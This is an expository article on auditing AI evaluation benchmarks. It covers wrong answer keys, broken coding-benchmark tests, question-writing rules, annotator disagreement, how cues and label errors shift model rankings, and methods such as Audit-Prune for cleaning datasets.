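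Agreement among models does not prove that an answer key is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. The study therefore uses the word "candidates" for the 134 questions on which its models unanimously disagreed with the key. Asking a different model is still better than asking the same one again. *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that a second model repeated a wrong answer 19% to 44% of the time, while the same model repeated it 41% to 77% when it answered afresh.

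Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did.

A team can check labels efficiently and still get an unbiased estimate of the error rate by checking all the disputed items plus a random sample of the others. Suppose models unanimously disagree with 30 of the 1,000 labels in the invented benchmark, and judges find that 27 of these are wrong. The judges then check 200 random items from the remaining 970 and find four errors, or 2%, which implies about 19 errors in the 970. The estimated total is 46 wrong labels, or 4.6%, with an interval of about 3.5% to 7.6%. If the team had checked only the disputed items, it would have reported 2.7%.

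*From Small to Large* (2026) used a similar mix to audit medical questions that twelve models had answered. It took 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve missed and 60 picked at random from those that all twelve solved. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received the questions shuffled and without the models' answers. It could see the published answer key but had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend the key, and a flag stood only if this reviewer rejected the key too.

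The first auditor flagged 136 questions, and 125 of those flags survived the defence. These included 60 of the 445 questions that divided the leading models (13%) and 59 of the 94 questions on which no model matched the answer key and at least eight agreed on another answer (63%). At most six were among the 60 questions that every model solved. These counts may be low, because the defence removes false alarms but can't recover errors that the first auditor missed.

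### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

In a coding benchmark, the answer key is a set of automatic tests. *SWE-bench* gives a model a description of a real problem in an open-source program and asks it to change the code. The model succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. A faulty test can therefore make the score wrong, just as a wrong label can.

To create SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench, expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems in 2024, three to each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500 problems, with at least six engineers to each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, and another team confirmed each fault.

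In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so correct solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

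The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. If the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the whole set would be faulty. That is still a lot for a set in which three experts had approved each problem. The experts probably missed some of the faults because an overly strict test looks reasonable beside the original solution, and the fault shows only when a different correct solution fails.

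OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed:

- AI agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a programmer could fill by looking around. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
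- Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Most faults were of four kinds: tests that were too strict, instructions that left out something the tests required, instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests so incomplete that a partial solution could pass. The engineers and agents chose overlapping categories in 74% of cases. They differed most on incomplete tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

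Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks. If 5% of the other 445 are also broken, that adds 22 broken tasks, or three percentage points. The filter may be especially likely to miss incomplete tests, because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate. Mixing a random sample of unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones, as the medical audit did, would have measured both how many broken tasks the filter missed and the reviewers' tendency to find fault with any task they receive.

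### Nineteen rules for clear questions

An item can have the right label and still be badly written. For multiple-choice questions, BenchMarker, the toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, checks the writing against 19 rules that educators have long used to review exams. They fall into three rough groups:

| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| A clear question | Ask one focused question; state the problem fully before the options; use clear language; leave out unnecessary information; avoid negative questions ("which is NOT"); avoid blanks and unfinished sentences |
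| Sound options | Have exactly one best answer; make wrong options plausible; match the grammar of the question and the other options; put numbers in ascending order; avoid vague terms such as "often"; avoid combinations such as "A and B only"; avoid "all of the above"; avoid "none of the above" |
| No giveaways | Don't repeat words from the question in the correct answer; avoid logical clues; don't build the correct answer from elements that recur in the wrong ones; keep options similar in length; avoid absolute terms such as "never" unless they are accurate |

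A language model checks each rule with a separate prompt, which includes three questions that break the rule and three that don't. To validate the judges, one researcher made 3,419 judgments on questions from AI benchmarks, and a second repeated 50 for each rule. They agreed at least 85% of the time on every rule. Balepur and colleagues also used 4,123 existing judgments on university exam questions. These are some of the results:

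| Judge | Accuracy, AI benchmarks | Kappa | Accuracy, university exams | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 0.50 | 87% | 0.30 |
| Command R | 77% | 0.38 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Always "no error" | 74% | 0.00 | 93% | 0.00 |

The agreement is moderate at best. On the university exams, a program that never reports an error would be more accurate than any of these models, though useless. For each rule, the final version of BenchMarker uses the model with the highest kappa. That should help, but agreement may be lower on new questions because the models were chosen using these same judgments.

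BenchMarker used these judges to check up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks. Questions from benchmarks based on student exams, such as MMLU and ARC, broke far fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or programs. HellaSwag's questions did worst, breaking about eight rules on average. Every one broke at least two, which education researchers consider unacceptable. In seven of the twelve benchmarks, over 90% of questions seemed to break two or more. Among the benchmarks not based on exams, SuperGPQA's questions, which experts wrote with help from language models, broke the fewest.

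The most common faults were ambiguous questions, questions that depended on the options to state the problem, unclear language, mismatched grammar and implausible wrong options. Models tend to do worse on questions that break several rules. Some benchmarks also had faults of their own. TruthfulQA was the only one in which correct answers often combined elements of the wrong ones, and the numerical options in AQuA, a set of algebra questions, were often unsorted.

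The comparison between kinds of benchmark is more reliable than the absolute figures, because false alarms add up over 19 rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the university exams imply that it reported an error in about 12% of cases where there was none. At that rate, and with independent mistakes, a flawless question would have a 68% chance of appearing to break two or more rules. MMLU questions appeared to break 12% of the rules on average, so false alarms might explain much of that result, but they can't explain HellaSwag's average of over 40%.

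HellaSwag's result is partly due to its format, though, because the rules forbid unfinished sentences. Balepur and colleagues accept that some rules don't suit every benchmark. For example, a test of whether models abstain when they should may need a "none of the above" option. The invented benchmark has no answer options, so only the rules on clear language and unnecessary information help much.

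### When judges disagree

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors from human label variation. An annotation error occurs when a person gives a label for an invalid reason, such as misreading the instructions, while label variation occurs when the item allows more than one answer, as with an ambiguous sentence. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compare chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

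Preferences are more subjective than facts, so errors should account for a larger share of the disagreements in a factual benchmark. But annotators can also disagree about questions that aren't matters of taste. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's research on natural language inference, in which disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and noise alone could not explain it.

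More judges can help separate the two causes. If 20 judges each make careless mistakes on 5% of items, independently of one another, six or more will make one on the same item only about once in 3,000 items. Carelessness alone is therefore unlikely to produce a 14-to-6 split. A common misconception still might, and then the majority can be wrong. For a factual item, the judges should look up the answer before concluding that there is more than one.

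With only two or three judges, the recorded reasons are more useful than the votes. Each judge can read the others' reasons and say whether they are valid. If a judge then withdraws their judgment, the disagreement came from an error. If the judges still think both readings are reasonable, the item has no single answer. In the invented benchmark, suppose a bridge opened to trains in 1932 and to cars in 1957. An editor who changes "The bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge opened in 1957" has not clearly made the sentence false, and more votes will not settle which opening the sentence refers to.

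Unclear instructions can produce disagreement too. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a researcher hand-checked a model's judgments of whether chatbots answered only what their sources covered. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.89 in the first round to 0.45 in the second, after the researcher added a category for answers with an extra claim attached. Of the twelve disagreements in the second round, five were the researcher's errors, three were the model's and four were borderline. Each round covered only 30 judgments, so both kappas are imprecise. Still, a team that changes its instructions should measure agreement again instead of quoting the old figure.

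A clear rule can settle some borderline cases, as FEVER's did for Shakira's citizenship, but the label then depends partly on the rule.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical check on whether a task as a whole tends to have single answers. It tests whether the labels look as if all annotators were aiming at one shared truth or as if their interpretations differed systematically. Combining the labels into one makes sense in the first case, but in the second a majority vote throws away valid answers.

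An audit should report wrong labels and items without a single answer as separate rates. Among the 445 medical questions that divided the leading models in *From Small to Large*, four had wrong keys and two had outdated ones (1.3% in total). Another 15 had an equally defensible alternative and 39 were ambiguous or flawed (12.1% in total). A single "error" rate of 13% would suggest that changing the key could correct all of these items, but it would correct only a few.

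## Estimating what the bias does to scores and rankings

A team cannot judge from an error rate alone how much the errors matter. It also has to check whether the bias changes the scores, the ranking of the models, or the conclusions the results support, since it can affect some of these and not others. If a cue raises every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same, but a claim that the best model exceeds 90% accuracy may be false. A cue that helps only one model barely changes the average score but may put the wrong model first. A cue that no model uses does not affect the scores, even if a classifier can predict the labels from it accurately.

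### When a cue changes the winner

Suppose two models are tested on the invented benchmark of 1,000 sentences. Model A does not use cues and has a real accuracy of 0.70. Model B has a real accuracy of 0.62, but half of the items contain a cue, such as "not", and B always predicts the label the cue points to. That label is right 95% of the time, so B's expected score is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.785, which ranks it above A. If the team balances the cue so that it is right only half the time, B's expected score falls to 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.56, which ranks it below A.

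The standard errors, in brackets, come from √(p(1 − p)/n). Those for the difference assume that the two models' errors are independent.

| Items | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original items | 0.700 (0.014) | 0.785 (0.013) | −0.085 (0.019) |
| 1,000 items with a balanced cue | 0.700 (0.014) | 0.560 (0.016) | +0.140 (0.021) |
| The 500 items without the cue | 0.700 (0.020) | 0.620 (0.022) | +0.080 (0.030) |

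B's lead on the original items is more than four standard errors, so a significance test would wrongly show that B is the better model. The balanced set ranks the models correctly but understates B's real accuracy, because B still relies on a cue that no longer predicts the answer. Only the items without the cue give B's real accuracy of 0.62, but with larger standard errors.

More generally, let a be a model's real accuracy, c the share of items with the cue, q the share of those on which the cue is right, and u the share on which the model follows it. The expected score is

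a + c × u × (q − a).

B overtakes A once B follows the cue on about 48% of the items that have it. If both models always followed the cue, A would score 0.825 and B 0.785. Both scores would be too high and the gap would be half its real size, but A would still rank higher. The ranking is therefore at risk mainly when some models use a cue more than others.

Scores on the items where the cue is wrong show which model uses it. The original set has 25 such items, and A should get 17 or 18 of them right, while B gets none.

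### Measuring the effect

The quickest method is to compare a model's accuracy on flawed and unflawed items, but the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 items are clumsily worded, and 240 of those are about obscure subjects, compared with 140 of the 700 clean items. A model gets 55% of the items on obscure subjects right and 85% of the others, whatever the wording. Its accuracy is 61% on the clumsy items and 79% on the clean ones, although the wording has no effect. Comparing items within the same subject would remove this error.

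Wrong labels can also make a benchmark seem harder than it is. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks built from pictures that earlier models had got wrong. On ImageNet-Hard, about half of the best model's apparent errors, out of 103 models tested, were on images whose accepted labels were all wrong.

Another method is to remove the flawed items and rank the models again. Any smaller set gives noisier results, so the team needs a control. For example, if one model gets 800 of 1,000 items right and another gets 780, with independent errors, the second model would come out ahead in more than a quarter of random subsets of 200 items. The team should draw many random subsets of the same size as the reduced set and check how often they change the ranking as much as removing the flawed items did. If the items come from several sources, each subset should take the same number from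 each source as the reduced set does. This separates the effect of the flaw from the effects of the smaller size and the changed mix of sources, but not from the effect of differences in difficulty within a source. Removing flawed items is also a form of selection, so the covariance formula for sample bias applies to it.

The most direct method is to rebuild the benchmark in another reasonable way, such as by rewording every item, and retest the same models. Each item then serves as its own control, provided that its meaning hasn't changed. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 paraphrases written by language models. Of the paraphrases that an automatic filter accepted, people approved 89% for changes of preposition but only 43% for changes between active and passive voice, and some of the models' attempts had lost relevant content.

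### Ten models on twelve benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues used the first two methods on the benchmarks they had checked with BenchMarker. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere. These are the models' average accuracies, with each benchmark counting equally:

| Flaw | Items with the flaw | Items without it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy is online | 78% | 76% |
| Shortcut in the options | 73% | 77% |
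| Two or more writing errors | 75% | 84% |

The difference in accuracy is largest and most consistent for writing errors. It appeared in all eleven benchmarks that allowed a comparison. HellaSwag did not allow one because every item had at least two errors. On SuperGPQA, models got 45% of the badly written questions right and 57% of the others. Poor wording probably explains part of the gap, but harder questions may also be harder to write well.

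Items with and without a flaw may also differ in difficulty, which can hide or exaggerate the flaw's effect on accuracy. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was 60% on items with a shortcut and 78% on the rest, even though a shortcut should make an item easier. One possible reason is that BenchMarker flags an item only if models fail to guess the hidden question, which may select unusual questions. On MMLU, accuracy was 85% on questions with a copy online and 75% on the others. This is consistent with memorisation, but many of the copies were on flashcard and tutoring sites, which may favour standard questions.

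For the ranking, Balepur and colleagues removed all items with a given flaw and compared the result with 100 random subsets of the same size. Removing shortcut items left all ten models in place, as did removing items with online copies. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved six models by one or two places:

| Model | All items | Without the badly written items | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
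| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) | 91.6% (1st) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2nd) | 93.7% (4th) | 90.8% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 96.1% (1st) | 90.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) | 89.9% (4th) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5th) | 91.9% (6th) | 87.2% (5th) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6th) | 92.7% (5th) | 86.8% (6th) |

The reduced set's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.927 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets averaged 0.986, and a permutation test found that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

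The random subsets also help interpret the scores. Removing the badly written items raised GPT-5's score by 8.0 points, but its score also rose by 3.8 points on the random subsets, probably because they matched the reduced set's mix of benchmarks, which no longer includes any HellaSwag items. Only the remaining 4.2 points can come from the writing errors or from differences in difficulty between items in the same benchmark.

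The change in ranking is less worrying because the four leading models started within two points of one another, so small effects could reorder them, and because some of the models helped to choose the items. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged seven of the 19 writing rules and rose from third to first. If a judge tends to mark questions as faulty when it answers them poorly, removing those questions will raise its own score. Using judges that are not in the ranking would avoid this.

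The stable ranking after shortcuts were removed is only mildly reassuring, because the change to the set was small and GPT-5's score moved by just 0.1 points. Dropping individual items also cannot remove a clue that runs through the whole dataset, such as the link between negation and truth in TruthfulQA.

### Two social-bias benchmarks, rebuilt

In the best-known study of rebuilt benchmarks, *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2023) changed two tests of gender stereotypes in ways that should not affect the bias being measured. The models they used are now very old.

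In WinoGender, a model reads a sentence about two people and decides which of them a pronoun refers to. In one, an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time from now on. It then gets the same sentence with "she". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which its answer changes, so higher means more bias. Selvam and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms, added clauses such as "who just returned from the beach", or added adjectives to one of the two people. These are five of the eight versions they compared:

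| Version | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | Longformer | UnifiedQA large | UnifiedQA base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Synonyms | 7.9 | 7.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 23.5 | 14.8 |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 25.5 | 15.6 |

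Synonyms raised every score and broke the tie between the first two models, but did not reverse the order of any pair. The added clauses did change the order, as SpanBERT tied for least biased on the original but came third when the clause followed the other person. The original has 240 male–female pairs, so SpanBERT's rise from 5.8% to 7.9% amounts to five pairs and could be chance. The ten-point rise for the large UnifiedQA model is much too big to be chance.

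The other benchmark, BiasNLI, has about two million sentence pairs, such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The right label is always neutral, so a higher share of neutral answers means less bias. Selvam and colleagues negated the verb in both sentences. The neutral share of one older model, ELMo-DA, fell from 41.6% to 13.4%, while that of a RoBERTa model rose from 15.3% to 20.0%. ELMo-DA therefore went from scoring as less biased than the RoBERTa model to scoring as more biased. The paper calls ELMo-DA's drop a reduction in bias, but its own definition of the score implies an increase. Negation reversed the order of two of the ten pairs of models, and adding clauses also reversed two.

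BiasNLI fills its sentences from a list of 164 occupations. To test how much the choice of occupations matters, Selvam and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of about 16 occupations each. The scores of three of the five models overlapped so much that their order depended on which subset was drawn. Such short lists exaggerate the variation, since scores from a fresh list of 164 should vary only about a third as much. But the scores still overlapped when the subsets contained half of the occupations.

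The researchers conclude that such benchmarks also measure errors unrelated to gender. This is convincing for BiasNLI, where a model that handles negation badly will look prejudiced. The WinoGender paper presented its dataset as a diagnostic that could reveal bias but not prove its absence, so using it to rank models goes beyond its intended purpose.

### Tests on newer models

Bias scores for newer models still depend on how the tester words the question. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with 200 statements of stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings of the question. In 17.1% of cases, the answer changed at least once. Some of these changes were random. Across three attempts, answers changed in 10.5% of cases when the wording varied and in 6.3% when it stayed the same.

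A model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, but the ranking of models mostly held. Kendall's tau with the combined ranking was at least 0.929 for four wordings and 0.714 for the fifth. Changing the task format had a larger effect. When the researchers put the same statements into four formats modelled on existing benchmarks, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. For five of those pairs, the confidence intervals for the difference between the two models lay on opposite sides of zero in different formats, so those reversals were not near-ties.

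Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found that a benchmark's format can determine whether a model looks biased at all. They converted existing benchmarks into two forms, one that asks about a single person, such as whether a school should hire Mary, and one that asks the model to choose between Mary and James. On one benchmark of favorable scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B treated women and men alike when asked about them separately, but picked the woman about 88% of the time when it had to choose. Both results can be accurate, because a model can say yes to both candidates, while a forced choice reveals even a slight preference if it is consistent. The difference between the forms disappeared when the context contained enough information to settle the answer.

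Some results do hold when the prompt is reworded. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a test of geographic bias, GPT-6 Luna had a social-bias score near zero because it rated almost every place about 5 out of 10. The researchers suspected that the model might be unbiased only under the published wording, so they tried four other versions. Its ratings for intelligence, morality and attractiveness stayed just as uniform.

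The effect on scores differs more clearly from the effect on rankings when questions have a right answer. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Of the 34 models tested, 28 did worse on the paraphrased MMLU questions, five did about the same and one did better. The rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. Scores may have fallen because the models had memorised the original wording, or because some paraphrases were flawed. The researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand.

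### Corrected answer keys

Correcting labels can change the ranking of systems even when rewording the items does not. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on picking the meaning of a word in context. It scored each system's answers to 4,861 items with the original answer key, a revised key from 2022, and a new key for which three lexicographers had reviewed doubtful items. The answers stayed the same, so only the labels could change the scores.

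| System | Original key | 2022 key | New key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |

SANDWiCH leads under the original key and trails by ten points under the new one. Specialised systems were trained on older hand-labelled text, and some of their errors match errors in the original key. GPT-5.5 helped select the items for review, which could have favoured it. But Claude Fable 5, released after that selection, gained nearly as much from the final correction (3.3 points, against 3.8 for GPT-5.5). Philippov and colleagues also compared the two models item by item and found that GPT-5.5 led by 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9, so results under the new key do not show which model is better.

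*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports the largest changes in ranking. Jin, Zhu and their colleagues corrected 48 of 100 random items from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. Systems moved by five places on average and by up to nine. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32.

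A typical fault was an answer key that counted duplicates. CHESS often lost a point for a correct query, while another system gained one by making the same mistake as the annotators. A gain of 19 points is not noise, but many of the smaller changes may be, because with 100 items each score has a standard error of four or five points.

### Why some rankings hold

Rank correlations are hard to compare across studies, partly because Spearman's and Kendall's are on different scales. The share of pairs of systems that change order is easier to interpret. Without ties, it is (1 − τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau. The figures below come from the published rankings or correlations:

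| Change to the benchmark | Systems | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions paraphrased (Lunardi and colleagues) | 34 | under 5% |
| Image labels corrected (*Hard or Mislabeled?*) | 103 | 5% |
| Badly written items removed (Balepur and colleagues) | 10 | 9% |
| Questions about stereotypes reworded (Gan and colleagues) | 8 | 0–14% |
| Word-meaning key corrected (Philippov and colleagues) | 11 | 15% |
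| WinoGender and BiasNLI rebuilt (Selvam and colleagues) | 5 | 0–22% |
| Database items corrected (Jin and Zhu) | 16 | roughly 40% |

The spread of abilities explains much of the variation. If a change to the benchmark shifts each model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of two points, two models one point apart will swap places 36% of the time, and two models ten points apart will swap about once in 5,000 times. The models in the paraphrasing study had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were far apart. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The effect of the prompt was about 14% as large as the spread between models, and the big jumps in rank were among models with similar scores in the middle of the ranking. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence that a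 benchmark can separate the best two.

The kind of flaw also matters. Rewording tends to lower most models' scores somewhat, whereas a wrong answer key raises the scores of systems that share its mistake and lowers the scores of those that don't, as model B's cue did in the worked example. The same effect reversed the translation rankings when a weak system's post-edits served as references. The number of errors alone doesn't determine how much the rankings change. Correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard raised the best model's score by eight points but reversed the order of only about one pair of models in twenty.

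Finally, the effect of the bias depends on the kind of score. Accuracy is an average over many items, and strong models beat weak ones on most benchmarks, whereas a bias score often depends on a few inconsistent answers and is not necessarily lower for better models. Some scores magnify instability by design. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a gap of 74.7 points between the share of problems that a model solves in at least one wording and the share it solves in every wording. This gap makes the model seem more unstable than it is, because even a model that is right 95% of the time in any wording, independently, would solve only 36% of problems in all of 20 wordings.

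A team can make scores depend less on wording without collecting more answers. Gan and colleagues compared ways of choosing 200 answers per model to estimate the model's average score over 360 templates. Using one template for all 200 gave an average error of 10.6 points and put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order. Drawing the 200 at random from all templates and statements cut these figures to 1.9 points and 4.8%.

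## Repairing the benchmark and recording how it was made

A wrong label needs correcting whatever else the team does. For a clue that runs through many items, there are five possible responses, and a team can combine them:

| Response | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the worst items | It is quick, and people have already checked the items that remain | The set shrinks and its mix of questions changes |
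| Rewrite items | The set keeps its size and topics | New text can contain new faults |
| Add balancing items | Nothing is lost, and old scores stay comparable on the original part | It is slow, and a model may recognise the new items |
| Change the answer format | Clues in the answer options disappear | Many questions don't work without options, and grading is harder |
| Keep the set and report the bias | Old results stay comparable, and the pattern may be true of the population | People will still quote the overall score |

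### How Audit-Prune removes items

Namjoo and colleagues, who found that six surface features help to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, also developed a way to remove the pairs most responsible. Namjoo and colleagues call it Audit-Prune. It works as follows:

1. Measure the six features of every answer and put them on a common scale by dividing by their standard deviations. Fit a logistic regression to predict which answers are true. This gives each feature a weight.
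2. Score each pair. For each feature, take the gap between the true answer and the false one. If it runs in the same direction as the average gap across the dataset, multiply its size by the size of the feature's weight. If not, count zero. The pair's score is the sum over the six features.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score.
4. Refit the regression on the remaining pairs and measure its cross-validated AUC. Return to step 2 unless the AUC has reached a chosen target, such as 0.53.
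5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore each one that leaves the AUC at or below the target. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

In symbols, the score of pair i is

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| × |Δz_if|,

where β_f is the weight of feature f, Δz_if is the pair's gap on that feature, and the sum includes only features on which the gap has the same sign as the average gap.

Suppose the negation count has a weight of 0.8, and true answers usually have more negations. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than its false answer scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 for that feature, while a pair whose false answer has more negations scores zero. The pairs with more negations in the false answer therefore tend to stay in the set, where they offset the remaining pairs with more negations in the true answer.

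The refitting is essential. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.583. Restoring pairs also helps. With a target of 0.53, it recovered 89 of the 403 pairs that the method had removed.

### What TruthfulQA-476 gains and loses

The cleaned set, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of the 790 pairs. The AUC of the six features fell from 0.715 to 0.528 (95% interval 0.503 to 0.557). Their accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. A stricter target of 0.51 would have left 401 pairs.

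Audit-Prune uses the same measurement that produced the AUC of 0.528 to decide when to stop and which pairs to restore, so the AUC is not an independent result. The set may also contain clues that the six features don't capture. A stronger check would be to repeat the test in which Qwen3-4B, trained on the answers alone, chose the correct answer in 83% of the two-choice pairs.

Namjoo and colleagues also ranked 14 open models, from DistilGPT2 to Qwen2.5-14B, on both the full and cleaned sets. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.915. Rankings on random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full-set ranking, but about 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the difference could be due to chance. A different ranking isn't necessarily worse, since a model that had relied on negation should rank lower on the cleaned set.

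AFLite removes the items that simple classifiers can predict from embeddings. When it cut the dataset to the same size, the AUC was 0.603. Audit-Prune clearly did better by this measure, but the measure is based on the six features that Audit-Prune was designed to balance. AFLite may have removed other clues that these features don't capture.

Pruning is a form of selection, and it removed a larger share of some topics than others. TruthfulQA-476 keeps all nine pairs in the "Subjective" category and 78 of 100 in "Misconceptions", but only 6 of 22 on superstitions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. Many superstition questions were probably removed because the right answer is so often that nothing happens. Weighting the categories would restore the mix of topics but not the removed questions, which had no chance of being kept. Namjoo and colleagues offer the cleaned set as a replacement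 for the full one, but reporting both scores seems safer.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". They wrote filters that removed 54% of the benchmark's questions, mainly those with predictable answers. A model trained on similar questions scored 57.1 on the full benchmark with the video and 44.7 without it. On the remaining questions it scored 48.7 and 32.0, so the gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, which is good evidence that the filters removed the right kind of question. But the filters also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues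 released the filtered version as a separate test.

### Training on the cleaned set

The best evidence that the cleaning removed a harmful pattern comes from the test with reversed cues, in which five of nine classifiers trained on TruthfulQA did worse than guessing. Namjoo and colleagues also trained the nine on random sets of 476 pairs and on TruthfulQA-476. These are their average accuracies on the 131 pairs with reversed cues and on another 131 with natural wording:

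| Training data | Accuracy, reversed cues | Accuracy, natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| Random 476 pairs | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| TruthfulQA-476 | 58.5% | 60.6% |

With reversed cues, eight of the nine classifiers did better after training on the cleaned set than on the full one, and five of those gains were statistically significant. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 27% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing, so it still relied partly on the cues. With natural wording, no classifier's performance changed significantly.

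With 131 pairs, the standard error of a single classifier's accuracy is about four points, and the models were all small and open. The reversed pairs are also odd, since a language model wrote them and an automatic check flagged a possible change in the false answer's meaning in 40 of 111 cases, though the researchers checked every pair against written sources before keeping it. Finally, the experiment tested training on TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot's score on TruthfulQA-476 measures its truthfulness better than its score on the full set.

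### Rewriting and its side effects

Removing a clue from every item is better in principle than removing the items that contain it, because the benchmark still covers the same topics. Ovcharov makes this point with a study by Watson and colleagues of 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims. Watson's team removed the language that gave away the outcome, and models predicted the outcomes almost as well as before, so the cases contained other useful evidence.

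Exam options are harder to repair in this way. When Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options of the Ukrainian exam questions, accuracy with the question hidden fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the new options were too attractive. Ovcharov considers below-chance accuracy as exploitable as the original leak, but the simplest way to exploit it gains little. A model that rejected its first choice and picked one of the other three at random would be right only 27.7% of the time.

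Repairs can also add faults of a different kind. Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on three revised benchmarks. Questions in MMLU-Redux broke no more writing rules than those in MMLU, but questions in MMLU-Pro and GoldenSwag broke more than those in the original benchmarks. In MMLU-Pro, where a language model wrote the six extra wrong options, the share of questions with a "wrong" option that was correct rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible options rose from 7% to 17%. For one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the answer key is "zero", but the machine-written option "does not change" is also correct.

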